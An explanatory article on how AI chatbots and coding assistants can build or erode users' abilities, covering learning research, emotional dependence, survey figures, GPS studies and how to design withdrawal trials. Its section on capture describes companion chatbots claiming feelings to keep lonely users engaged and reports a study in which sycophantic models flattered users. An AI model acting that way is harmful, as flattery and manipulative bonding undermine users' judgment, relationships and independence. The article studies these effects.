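# Dependence on AI Tools: Telling Design That Builds Users' Abilities from Design That Makes Them Reliant

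## What it means to depend on an AI tool

Dependence on an AI tool is reliance that harms a person by making them less able or less willing to do without it. The tools are mostly chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of text. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Some people rely on AI tools for skilled work such as solving problems or writing code, and others for comfort and company. Either habit can leave a person better or worse off, and the harm can go unnoticed for a long time because the tool keeps working.

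Suppose two students, Ruth and Daniel, have the same ten homework problems on the volumes of solids. Ruth asks a chatbot for the solution to each problem and copies it out. Daniel tries each problem first, asks the chatbot for a hint when he gets stuck, and has it check his working at the end. Both hand in ten correct answers, and their teacher, who sees only the homework, gives both full marks.

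The homework measures assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the AI tool. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does that task, or a similar one, without it. Ruth and Daniel have the same assisted performance, but their unassisted performance may differ widely. To find out, the teacher would have to take the chatbot away and set ten more problems. Researchers do this on a larger scale in a withdrawal trial, in which some people practise with a tool, others practise without it, and then everyone takes a test without it.

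Ruth's messages are answer requests: she asks for the finished solution rather than a hint, an explanation or a check of her own attempt. Both students are doing what is called cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a task's mental work to something outside one's head, as people have long done with shopping lists and calculators. Ruth hands over nearly all of the work, while Daniel hands over only the steps he could not manage and the checking, which is also a skill.

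Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the difference in symbols. Y is the immediate output, in this case the homework. K₀ is what a person can do unassisted before a period of use, and K₁ is what they can do unassisted afterwards, including after a delay and on new problems. The change in ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀, and Y can rise while ΔK is zero or negative. Fan also separates the help an interface offers from the thinking a user does. Daniel could keep asking for hints until nothing remained to solve, and Ruth could check each solution line by line for mistakes. The user's own share of the thinking probably drives ΔK, but nobody has established this, because experimenters have so far randomised which interface people use and not how much of the thinking they do.

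Ruth's way of working is common. Fan reports that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, classified about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as "direct", meaning that the student gives an instruction and receives an output with very little engagement in between. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and that 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way. These figures don't measure what the students learned.

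### Why good assisted work says little about learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what can be measured during practice or just after it, which fluctuates, and learning as the lasting change that shows up later and in new situations. The paper reviews experiments in which changing the practice conditions improved one and harmed the other.

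One of those experiments uses Ruth and Daniel's material. Rohrer and Taylor taught people to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some practised one shape at a time, and they solved more problems during practice than those who practised the shapes in mixed order. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) reports that a week later they solved 20% of new problems, against 63% for the mixed-order group. Baddeley and Longman found something similar when the British postal service asked them how to train its workers to type postcodes. Workers who practised in long daily sessions reached a given level in fewer days, but those who spread out their practice retained the skill better.

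Learners do not notice this. In another experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people studied paintings by twelve artists and then tried to identify who had painted new ones. Some artists' paintings were shown together in a block, and others were interleaved with other artists' work. Most people did better with the interleaved artists, but most said afterwards that they had learned more from the blocks. A student's feeling that a tool is helping her learn is therefore weak evidence that it is.

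Bjork and Bjork explain such results by attributing two properties to each memory. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, given the cues at hand. Storage strength is how firmly it connects to the other things the person knows. Performance at any moment depends entirely on retrieval strength, but the conditions that raise retrieval strength fastest are not the ones that build the most storage strength. Practicing something that is already fully accessible adds little storage strength, while recalling it with effort after some forgetting adds a lot. A chatbot can separate performance from memory further than any practice schedule can, because with it open, Ruth can produce perfect work while hardly using her memory.

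This leads to the idea of desirable difficulties, conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but improve long-term retention. Examples include spacing out sessions, mixing topics, and testing oneself instead of rereading. The most relevant to AI tools is the generation effect, in which people remember an answer better if they produced it than if somebody showed it to them. Bjork and Bjork write that if you look up an answer you could have worked out, you "rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity".

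The learner has to be able to overcome the difficulty. Bjork (2016) writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the prior knowledge or cues needed to produce the answer. A beginner who has never seen the formula for a cone gains nothing from a chatbot that withholds it. So the theory favours Daniel's hints over Ruth's solutions, but it does not support a tool that gives no help.

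Most of this research predates chatbots and concerns memory and movement tasks over days or weeks. It gives good reason to expect harm from habitually asking for answers, but it doesn't estimate how much. Later trials that tested people after taking an AI tool away found losses in ability under some designs and gains under others.

Reliance is regular use of a tool for some purpose, and it may be good or bad for the user. An engineer who has used a calculator for thirty years and can no longer do long division relies on the calculator, but he has probably lost nothing he cares about. Reliance becomes dependence when losing the ability or the willingness to work without the tool harms the person. For Ruth, the harm comes when she takes the exam. A programmer may still be able to write a function alone but no longer start without the assistant open, so an outage stops her work.

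### Emotional dependence

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for ongoing social or emotional interaction. A general assistant counts if someone confides in it every night. A person is emotionally dependent on an AI when their reliance on it for comfort or company has become compulsive, exclusive, or damaging to their judgment or relationships.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) call much the same thing emotional overreliance and explain why it is hard to define. Researchers who study AI advice have a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether a person accepted advice that was wrong or harmful. With comfort, there is no wrong answer to check for. Setting a limit would mean deciding how much emotional support from a machine is too much, so Nguyen and colleagues look at the character of the reliance instead.

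A person can be very fond of an AI companion without being emotionally dependent on it. A widower might talk to one every evening and be sad to lose it, but still see his friends as often as before and make up his own mind. He uses it often and feels affection and attachment, but he is not emotionally dependent. A student who chats for only ten minutes a day may well be dependent if she can no longer calm down without the chatbot, or can't answer a friend's message without first asking it what to write.

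Separation distress is the sadness or anxiety a person feels when conversations with an AI end or they lose access to it. Displacement is time or trust given to an AI that would otherwise have gone to other people. The widower might feel separation distress without any displacement.

Attachment is still worth watching as a warning sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, looked for potential disempowerment, roughly the risk that users lose control of their own beliefs, values or actions. The risk was higher in conversations where users showed either attachment or reliance and dependency. Among the conversations that carried the risk, attachment was one of the two factors most closely associated with signs that the harm had happened. These are correlations, and distress might well cause both the attachment and the harm.

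*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adds a distinction from psychology between liking an experience and wanting to seek it again. The two usually go together. Someone who increasingly wants conversations with an AI but enjoys them less may be becoming dependent, and neither hours of use nor a satisfaction score would show it.

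### Capture and ordinary incentives

Capture means keeping people using a product through features or business arrangements that do not serve them, such as emotional pressure or making it hard to leave. It can produce dependence. A companion chatbot might keep a lonely user engaged by claiming to have feelings, describing an invented life, or saying it values the user. Behaviour like this, which builds a bond with the user, is called relationship-seeking behaviour.

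But Ruth's chatbot answered the question she asked and did nothing to keep her using it. Users can also form emotional ties to products that weren't designed to encourage them. Nguyen and colleagues note such ties with general-purpose assistants, and in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose even among people talking to deliberately cold and formal versions of the model. Capture also occurs without dependence. A firm may stay with an AI product because it cannot get its records out, even though its staff could easily do the work by hand. An auditor who finds no manipulative features in a product has therefore ruled out one cause of dependence, but should still test whether users depend on the product.

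Ordinary incentives can favour dependence even when nobody intends it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of responses, which shifts the model toward responses that people rate highly. Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings typically concern brief, isolated interactions, while people go on using the product for months. A rater who compares two replies to Ruth's question will probably prefer the one with the complete, correct solution, and the rating won't measure whether Ruth can do the next problem alone.

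People can prefer AI advice that benefits them less. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants considered a conflict with another person and got a response from either a sycophantic model, which flattered and agreed with them, or a non-sycophantic one. Participants who got the sycophantic response were 28% less willing to repair the conflict in an experiment with hypothetical cases and 10% less willing in one with live chats. They also rated the responses higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

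Companies track retention, the share of users who return after a week or a month. By that measure, Ruth is a success and Daniel is a lost customer if he masters volumes and stops logging in. Measuring over a longer period would only partly help. Kirk and colleagues found that people were less engaged by a relationship-seeking model after several weeks than its early appeal suggested, so a company that tracked enjoyment over months would have less reason to build one. A company that tracked return visits might have just as much reason, since the same users reported a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

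### How many people use chatbots for support or company

Surveys differ widely on this, largely because their questions differ. The narrowest questions are in Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered 5,119 US adults, and in McClain and colleagues' survey of 1,458 teenagers. Kirk and colleagues questioned 2,028 UK adults before their trial began. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, uses the broadest definition, which includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which is entertainment.

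| Survey | Population | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Casual conversation | 16% |
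| Kirk and colleagues, published 2025 | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven social, personal or entertainment uses | 27% |

The 27% is far higher than Pew's 4% because it includes other uses, such as entertainment. Two thirds of that group had used AI to entertain themselves, and only a fifth, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to it when lonely. The UK figure of 33% is harder to reconcile with the American ones. It includes people who did this once in a year, and the question combined social interaction with emotional support. The weekly share is a better guide to reliance. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports of companion use as high as 70% among US teenagers, presumably based on a definition much broader than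 seeking support.

General assistants have far more users than dedicated companions. Pew Research Center found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.ai, a service for talking with invented characters. In the Elon group, the figures were 83% and 8%. These figures count use for any purpose, so they don't show where the emotional conversations took place, but the UK survey found a similar gap, with 68% using general-purpose AI and 5% using AI designed for companionship. Character.ai is more popular among some teenagers. ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* reports that 14% of those in lower- and middle-income households use it.

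In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share of adults who say they get emotional support from chatbots falls steeply with age, from 20% of those under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over. Young adults are also the most likely to think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, at 49% of adults under 30 compared with 39% of all adults (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). But when Pew Research Center asked chatbot users about their own relationships, 72% said chatbots neither help nor hurt, 13% said they help and 15% said they hurt.

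None of these surveys measured emotional dependence. The closest was a question to the Elon group about losing the ability to talk to AI about personal matters. In that group, 24% said they would miss it a lot, equivalent to between 6% and 7% of adult internet users, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Missing it a lot indicates attachment, which may be harmless. Imagining the Digital Future Center also found that 20% of the group had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

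## Deciding which abilities a user should keep

Taking a tool away from its users can show what they are no longer able to do, but not whether it matters. Nearly every tool costs people some ability. Most owners of washing machines are bad at washing clothes by hand, and nobody worries about them. So before measuring anything, a designer, teacher or employer has to decide which losses would count as harm. Five steps are enough for most tools:

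1. Name the ability narrowly. "Programming" is too broad to decide about, but "noticing that a program will charge a customer twice" is specific enough.
2. List what the user would still need the ability for if the tool did the task. If there is nothing on the list, nobody needs to measure the loss.
3. Find out whether using the tool gives the user practice in the ability or takes the practice away.
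4. Find out whether this user already has the ability or is still acquiring it.
5. Settle whose wishes count, and ask those people how much of the ability to keep.

### The case for letting a skill go

The engineer who has forgotten long division seems to have lost something trivial, and one argument in philosophy implies that he may have lost nothing. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street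 even before he looked up the address.

Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource can be part of a person's mind even if it is sometimes unavailable, as long as it is generally there when the person needs it. A slide rule that an engineer always wears on his belt would meet this condition. They are answering the objection that a notebook can get lost, while people can take their memories anywhere, and they point out that brains fail too, through sleep, drink or injury. On this view, someone who does sums on a calculator he always carries still has the ability to do them, and the calculator is part of that ability.

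Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his mind because he consults it constantly, can access it easily and trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers add, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted each entry earlier. They expected the internet of 1998 to fail several of these conditions for most people. For many users, a chatbot on a phone now meets the first two. Trust is the problem, because the chatbot composes new answers that the user has never accepted, and some of them are wrong.

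The argument is also about what counts as part of a mind, not whether it is safe to move an ability into a tool. If anything, it makes losing the tool more serious. Clark and Chalmers compare removing the external part to removing part of the brain, and they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. By that reasoning, cancelling Otto's account would be something like a brain injury if a company ran his notebook as a subscription service.

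### Reasons to keep it

The tool may fail or be withdrawn. Jamming made GPS unreliable for millions of people during the war between Israel and Hezbollah in 2023–2025. *Human navigation under GPS jamming*, which surveyed 187 people and then a nationally representative sample of 402, found that losing GPS greatly distressed respondents. They reported memorising routes, using offline maps and driving to new places less often, but they also kept relying on GPS.

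A user may need to keep a skill in order to check the tool's output. Someone who means to multiply 40 by 250 but leaves off a zero will get 1,000 from a working calculator, and she will notice the error only if she has a sense of how big the answer should be. This reason is stronger for chatbots, which make mistakes themselves. It weakens as a tool improves, and it disappears if the user's checks catch nothing that the tool or another check would miss.

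Losing one skill may weaken others that depend on it. Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2019), in *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities*, tested a model in which long-term GPS use is associated with weaker mental rotation and perspective-taking, which in turn predict poorer learning of new places. Their data are correlational, but they give a reason to check whether a skill that seems dispensable supports one the user needs.

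Finally, a person may simply value being able to do something. A walker who enjoys finding her own way loses something when she follows turn-by-turn directions, even if her phone never fails.

These reasons call for different amounts of skill. To get through an outage, a person must be able to do the whole task, even if slowly. To check a tool, she may only need to recognise a bad answer, which is often easier than producing a good one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), which is about tools for checking factual claims, says that retained ability matters most when people use the tool repeatedly, the task involves strategies they can learn, they will probably face similar situations without equivalent help, and mistakes have serious consequences.

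### What use of a tool leaves behind

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology appear in assisted performance, while the person is using it. Effects of it are the changes in unassisted performance that remain when the person works alone. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* uses the example of a pianist, who may keep better time while a metronome is ticking or may have become a more rhythmic player. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person works with the technology.

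In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes two kinds of tool. He calls an abacus a complementary cognitive artefact because expert users develop a mental model of it and can then put the physical one aside. He calls a mechanical calculator a competitive cognitive artefact because it increases what people can do while they have it, but without it they are "no better than when we started". The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes the difference to whether users can see the steps of the calculation. An abacus displays them, while a calculator hides them, so the user has nothing to rebuild in her head.

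By Krakauer's definition, a competitive tool has no lasting benefit, but showing that it does harm takes further evidence. His classification also works less well for tools that people can use in several ways, so it is safer to classify each way of using a tool than the tool itself. A student can ask a chatbot to show its steps or to give only the answer. Navigation apps also differ. Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory* describes one that guides people with audio beacons instead of turn-by-turn directions, which presumably leaves more of the route-finding to them.

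### The example of satellite navigation

Krakauer names GPS as a competitive artefact, and there is enough research on it to try out both distinctions. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies. Eight experiments measured effects with GPS, meaning how well people found their way while it was on. In six of them, GPS users did better than people with other aids or none. Only one experiment tested wayfinding before and after a period of use, about three hours a week for three months, and it found no significant change.

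Other studies come closer to measuring the effects of GPS. Miola and colleagues pooled them and found that people who used GPS more knew less about the layout of their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and rated their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). Both correlations are small, and 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. There were exceptions, including an experiment in which people who had followed GPS later drew more of an area's paths than people who had asked for directions.

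Someone who knows little about one district may still be good at learning new ones. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested this more general ability in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They had 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, find objects without GPS in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. The drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use had worse spatial memory. Thirteen of the 50 came back about three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to show a steeper decline.

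It is still unclear whether GPS caused the decline. Dahmani and Bohbot think it did, because the heavier users had not adopted it to compensate for what they felt was a poor sense of direction. Miola and colleagues suspect that weak navigators rely on GPS more and get weaker as a result. Thirteen people are too few to decide between these explanations. The research supports Krakauer's label in that GPS has clear benefits during use and no demonstrated lasting ones, but there is only weak evidence that users end up worse at navigating than when they started.

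Even a real loss of ability might be worth accepting. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 drivers aged 65 and over. Those who used satellite navigation drove about 6,900 miles a year, against 5,500 for those who did not. Users also drove more among people who scored poorly on a test of orientation. This may just be because people who drive a lot have more use for it. But if it does help a hesitant 75-year-old get out of the house, that matters more than a somewhat worse mental map. An ambulance driver in a region where satellite signals are jammed should keep the ability to navigate without it.

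### Formed and forming abilities

Morrissey and colleagues found no link between how often these drivers used navigation and their scores on objective tests of orientation and memory. The drivers had 49 years' experience on average, so they had learned to find their way long before they could buy a satellite navigation device. Many of Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers were young enough to have had GPS since soon after they started driving. The two studies used different tests, so age may not explain why their results differ, but the age difference is a reason to ask how much of a skill people had learned before they started using the tool.

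Fan separates people whose capability in a domain is largely formed from those whose capability is still forming. People with a formed ability could do the work they delegate and can judge the result, but learners who delegate miss the practice that would have built the ability, and they can't yet tell a good result from a plausible one. The same person can be in both groups, as when an experienced programmer starts using an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code).

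Abilities people already have also fade without use. Trattner cites research on automated cockpits which found that pilots' rarely practised skills had declined, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. An expert may only need to practise occasionally without the tool, while a learner needs to practise before the tool takes over.

Reports of how much AI helps people at work call for caution. Fan points out that data on the use of AI assistants come mostly from skilled workers, while the trials that measure learning mostly involve students and novices. A company whose experienced staff do well with an assistant has therefore learned little about how it affects trainees.

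### Whose judgment decides

At the start of term, Ruth wanted to pass the exam. Late at night, she wants the answers to her homework. Her teacher wants her to understand volumes. A tool that helps with one of these aims may work against another.

What users want while using a tool is the easiest thing to observe but the least reliable guide to which abilities they should keep, because using the tool can change what they want. Krakauer compares recommender systems, which choose what to show people, to the lotus in the *Odyssey*. The sailors who ate it stopped wanting to go home, so asking whether they were satisfied with it would have been no use.

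A better standard is reflective endorsement, which means that the user would approve of the arrangement after learning its drawbacks and thinking it over away from the task. A designer can approximate this by asking people before they start which abilities they want to keep, then, after some months, showing them how well they do without the tool and asking again. Users need to see these results because people misjudge how much they have learned, as Bjork and Bjork's experiments showed. The method isn't perfect, since months of use may have changed what a person wants even on reflection. An adult who understands the trade-off and is happy to forget how to read a map is entitled to do so, even if the designer dislikes that choice.

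Other people's aims count when the user's ability affects them. Passengers are at risk if a pilot cannot fly by hand, so an airline may insist on practice that the pilot would rather skip. A teacher's authority is narrower and comes from the purpose of the course. Employers have mixed motives, because a firm that expects a trainee to leave in two years gains from her output now but little from her skill later. A reasonable rule is that users decide, on reflection, which abilities to keep when only they would bear the loss, and that when others are at risk, those people's interests determine the minimum level of ability the user must keep.

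### Two programmers with the same assistant

Leila is a year into her first programming job, and Marcus has been a programmer for twenty years. Both have to write code that takes card payments, and the same AI assistant produces it for them in a minute. The code passes every test they run, but if the connection drops after the bank takes the money and before the confirmation arrives, the program tries again and charges the customer twice.

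Neither of them has much use for remembering the payment library's exact commands. The assistant and the manual both supply the commands, and a wrong one usually stops the program at once. Unless one of them values knowing the commands by heart, both can let this ability go, but the same reasoning does not apply to noticing the double charge.

| Step | Leila | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| What is the ability needed for? | Checking the assistant's code, and designing larger systems later | Checking the assistant's code and Leila's |
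| Does using the assistant give practice? | Very little, if she accepts code that passes its tests | Some, because he reads the code looking for faults |
| Is the ability formed? | No, she has never met this fault | Yes, he has fixed it many times |
| Whose wishes count? | Her own on reflection, and the employer's on behalf of customers | The same |
| What should happen? | She plans for dropped connections herself before seeing the assistant's version | The assistant writes the code and he goes on reviewing it |

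Leila's manager may object that her way takes an extra day. For this one payment system he could be right, since Marcus will catch the fault anyway. But when Marcus retires, the firm will need somebody else who can catch such faults. Fan cites economists who model this problem, in which automating entry-level tasks removes the work that teaches juniors skills nobody has written down. If assistants come to catch such faults more reliably than Marcus does, the firm will have less reason to train Leila to catch them, and it should go through the steps again.

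Marcus's answers can also change. If the firm moves its payments to a programming language he has never used, he will still know to look for double charges, but he won't know how they arise in the new code. For that part of the job, he is in Leila's position. He may also be slower to notice what he doesn't know, because his experience makes the assistant's code look familiar. Fan's example of a professional whose ability is still forming comes from a trial where software engineers learned a new library, and those who used AI scored lower on a later quiz.

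## Testing whether users can work without the tool

Suppose Leila's employer has forty trainees and wants to know whether the coding assistant is making them worse at noticing faults such as the double charge. The employer needs to know how good these trainees would be by now if they had practised without it. Nobody can observe that for a single trainee, but a withdrawal trial can estimate it for a group. Reading the trainees' code isn't enough, because the assistant wrote much of it. Switching the assistant off for a day and watching them struggle isn't enough either, because trainees who had never used one might struggle just as much.

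### Running a withdrawal trial

A full trial goes like this:

1. Test everyone without the tool. The score is a person's baseline ability, K₀.
2. Assign people at random to practise with the tool or without it.
3. Have both groups practise the same kind of task for the same length of time.
4. Take the tool away from everyone.
5. Test everyone immediately, still without the tool.
6. Test everyone again after a delay of a week or more.
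7. Build both later tests from new problems, including some unlike the practice problems, to see whether the skill transfers.

A later test gives K₁, and the effect of the tool is the difference between the two groups' average changes in ability:

effect = (average K₁ − K₀ with the tool) − (average K₁ − K₀ without it)

Suppose trainees who practise with the assistant go from finding 40% of planted faults to finding 55%, while the others go from 40% to 65%. The effect is 15 − 25 = −10 percentage points. Both groups improved, so the assistant didn't take away a skill the trainees already had, but those who used it learned less. With experienced programmers, the same −10 might arise because those who used the assistant got ten points worse while the others stayed the same, and then they would have lost skill they already had. It therefore helps to report each group's change as well as the effect.

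The effect also depends on what the comparison group does during practice. Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that spends the same time on something unrelated. The protocol is for tools that check factual claims, but it suits other skills too. In Trattner's made-up example, people who practised with AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly, people who practised alone also get 70%, and people who did not practise get 60%. In that case, practising with AI taught people something, but no more than practising alone would have. A teacher deciding whether to allow chatbots for homework should compare homework done with them to homework done alone. A firm whose staff would otherwise get no practice could reasonably use the comparison group that did not practise.

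Testers also need to define "without the tool." A trainee whose assistant is down at work can still open the manual and search the web, so a test that forbids both would measure something the employer may not care about. Trattner advises stating in advance which other resources people may use, and checking that those who take part from home haven't opened a different chatbot.

For the delayed test, Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups if people will use the tool for years. The new problems can be near to the practice problems or far from them. A near problem for Leila would be another payment program with the same fault. A far one might be a theatre booking system that reserves two seats when the connection drops, since the same precaution applies in a different setting. The baseline and later tests should use different problem sets of equal difficulty, with half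 the people getting set A first and the other half set B.

### A worked example with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short withdrawal trials with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on getting the answers right.

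People with the chatbot solved more of the practice problems and skipped fewer. On the three test problems, the former chatbot users solved 57% and the controls 74%. Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, was −0.45. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

That gap is probably too large. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 chatbot users. Random assignment should have put about the same share of weak students in each group, but a weak student with a chatbot could easily get three right. The control group therefore lost its weakest members, while the chatbot group kept most of them.

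By a rough calculation, the exclusions could account for most of the 17-point gap, though probably not all of it. If the chatbot group had lost the same share of people as the controls, about 26%, it would have lost another 44. If those 44 had solved 20% of the test problems, which is a guess, the remaining 141 would have averaged about 69%, and the gap would shrink to roughly 5 points. It would disappear only if the 44 had solved almost none of the problems.

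Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. Everyone did three easy fraction problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers excluded anyone who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, which removed 11.7% of the chatbot group and 12.9% of the controls. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared before the test, so that both groups were interrupted in the same way. The chatbot group scored 71% and the controls 77%, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant (d = −0.20). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, about 140 in each group, the scores were 78% and 85%.

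This second experiment has a baseline, so the formula applies. Liu and colleagues report the change from pretest to test separately for different kinds of chatbot user. The average change, weighted by the number of people of each kind, is about −4 points for the whole chatbot group, compared with +1 for the controls. The effect is therefore about −5 points. This is close to the simple gap of 6 points, as expected when random assignment makes the groups similar at the start.

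The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other.

| Experiment | People analysed (chatbot, control) | Solved: chatbot | Solved: control | Skipped: chatbot | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 120 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
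| 2. Fractions with pretest | 308, 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85, 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The skip rates were meant to measure willingness to work alone. Former chatbot users skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but in the second the difference was small and not significant (d = 0.10, p = 0.24). The reading result also calls for some caution, because the researchers counted any answer within five seconds as a skip. The evidence that people gave up more readily is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solved fewer problems.

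Skipped problems count as unsolved, so skipping also lowers the solve rate. Among the problems people attempted in the first experiment, former chatbot users got about 71% right and controls about 83%, so skipping does not explain the whole gap. But participants were paid a flat fee of a few dollars and nothing depended on their answers, so someone who skipped a fraction problem might well persist in an exam.

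The experiments also leave out two of the steps above. Everyone took the test straight after losing the chatbot, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next day. The fraction experiments also hardly tested transfer. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice set. The controls had worked it out themselves then, while many chatbot users had presumably copied the answer. The trials do show that ten to fifteen minutes of practice with an answer-giving chatbot left people somewhat worse at the next few problems than practice without it.

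### Why the comparison of answers with hints is weaker

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the chatbot group how they had used it. Most (61%) said they mainly got answers, 27% said hints or clarifications, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who got hints or clarifications and 77% for the control group. These results alone don't establish that getting answers caused the lower scores or that hints are safe.

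That may be true, but people chose how to use the chatbot. Someone who wants to finish quickly will probably ask for answers during practice and put less effort into the test. The three kinds of user had scored about equally on the pretest, but its three easy problems can't show much about who can solve hard ones or who is willing to try.

Such differences can matter a lot. The people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the controls, although both groups had practised without AI. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have taught them anything, so they were probably good at fractions or keen to do them. The control group includes similar people, but also people who would have asked a chatbot for answers, and they may well have scored below 77% too. To find out whether hints are better than answers, experimenters must randomly assign people to a chatbot that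 gives one or the other, as Bastani and colleagues did with high-school students.

### How many people a trial needs

Small trials often miss real effects. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is as large as they expect, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number needed in each group is approximately

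n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For an effect of d = 0.45, as in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, this gives about 78 people per group. For d = 0.20, as in the second, it gives about 390. Halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. A researcher who believed the first result and recruited 78 people per group would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. The second experiment, with around 290 per group, had about a two-in-three chance.

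The difference in skipping was smaller still. Reliably detecting an effect of d = 0.10 takes nearly 1,600 people per group, so the non-significant result in the second experiment doesn't show that the chatbot had no effect on persistence. The confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.26, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or almost as large as the 0.27 found for persistence in the first experiment. Trattner recommends that anyone claiming a tool does no harm decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit.

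A delayed test needs extra people because some never come back. In a study of AI fact-checking that Trattner describes, 474 of 552 participants returned after about eight days. If researchers need 390 people per group and expect 80% to return, they should recruit about 490 per group. They should also report who dropped out of each group, because if the weakest chatbot users don't return, the tool will look safer than it is. Exclusions can distort results in the same way, as in the fractions experiment.

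A good baseline test reduces the number of participants needed. If baseline scores correlate with later scores at 0.6, statistically adjusting for the baseline cuts the required sample by about a third. Simply subtracting the baseline score (K₀) from the later score (K₁) reduces the sample by less. If the correlation is below 0.5, as it may be with a pretest of only three questions, subtracting makes the estimate noisier than ignoring the baseline would.

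With 20 trainees per group, Leila's employer could reliably detect only a large effect, of about d = 0.9 or more. It would do better to have every trainee practise some skills with the assistant and others without it, assigning the skills at random for each person. It could then compare each trainee's performance on the two sets of skills. The method fails if practising one skill improves the others, so the skills have to be fairly separate.

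### How much thinking people do before they ask

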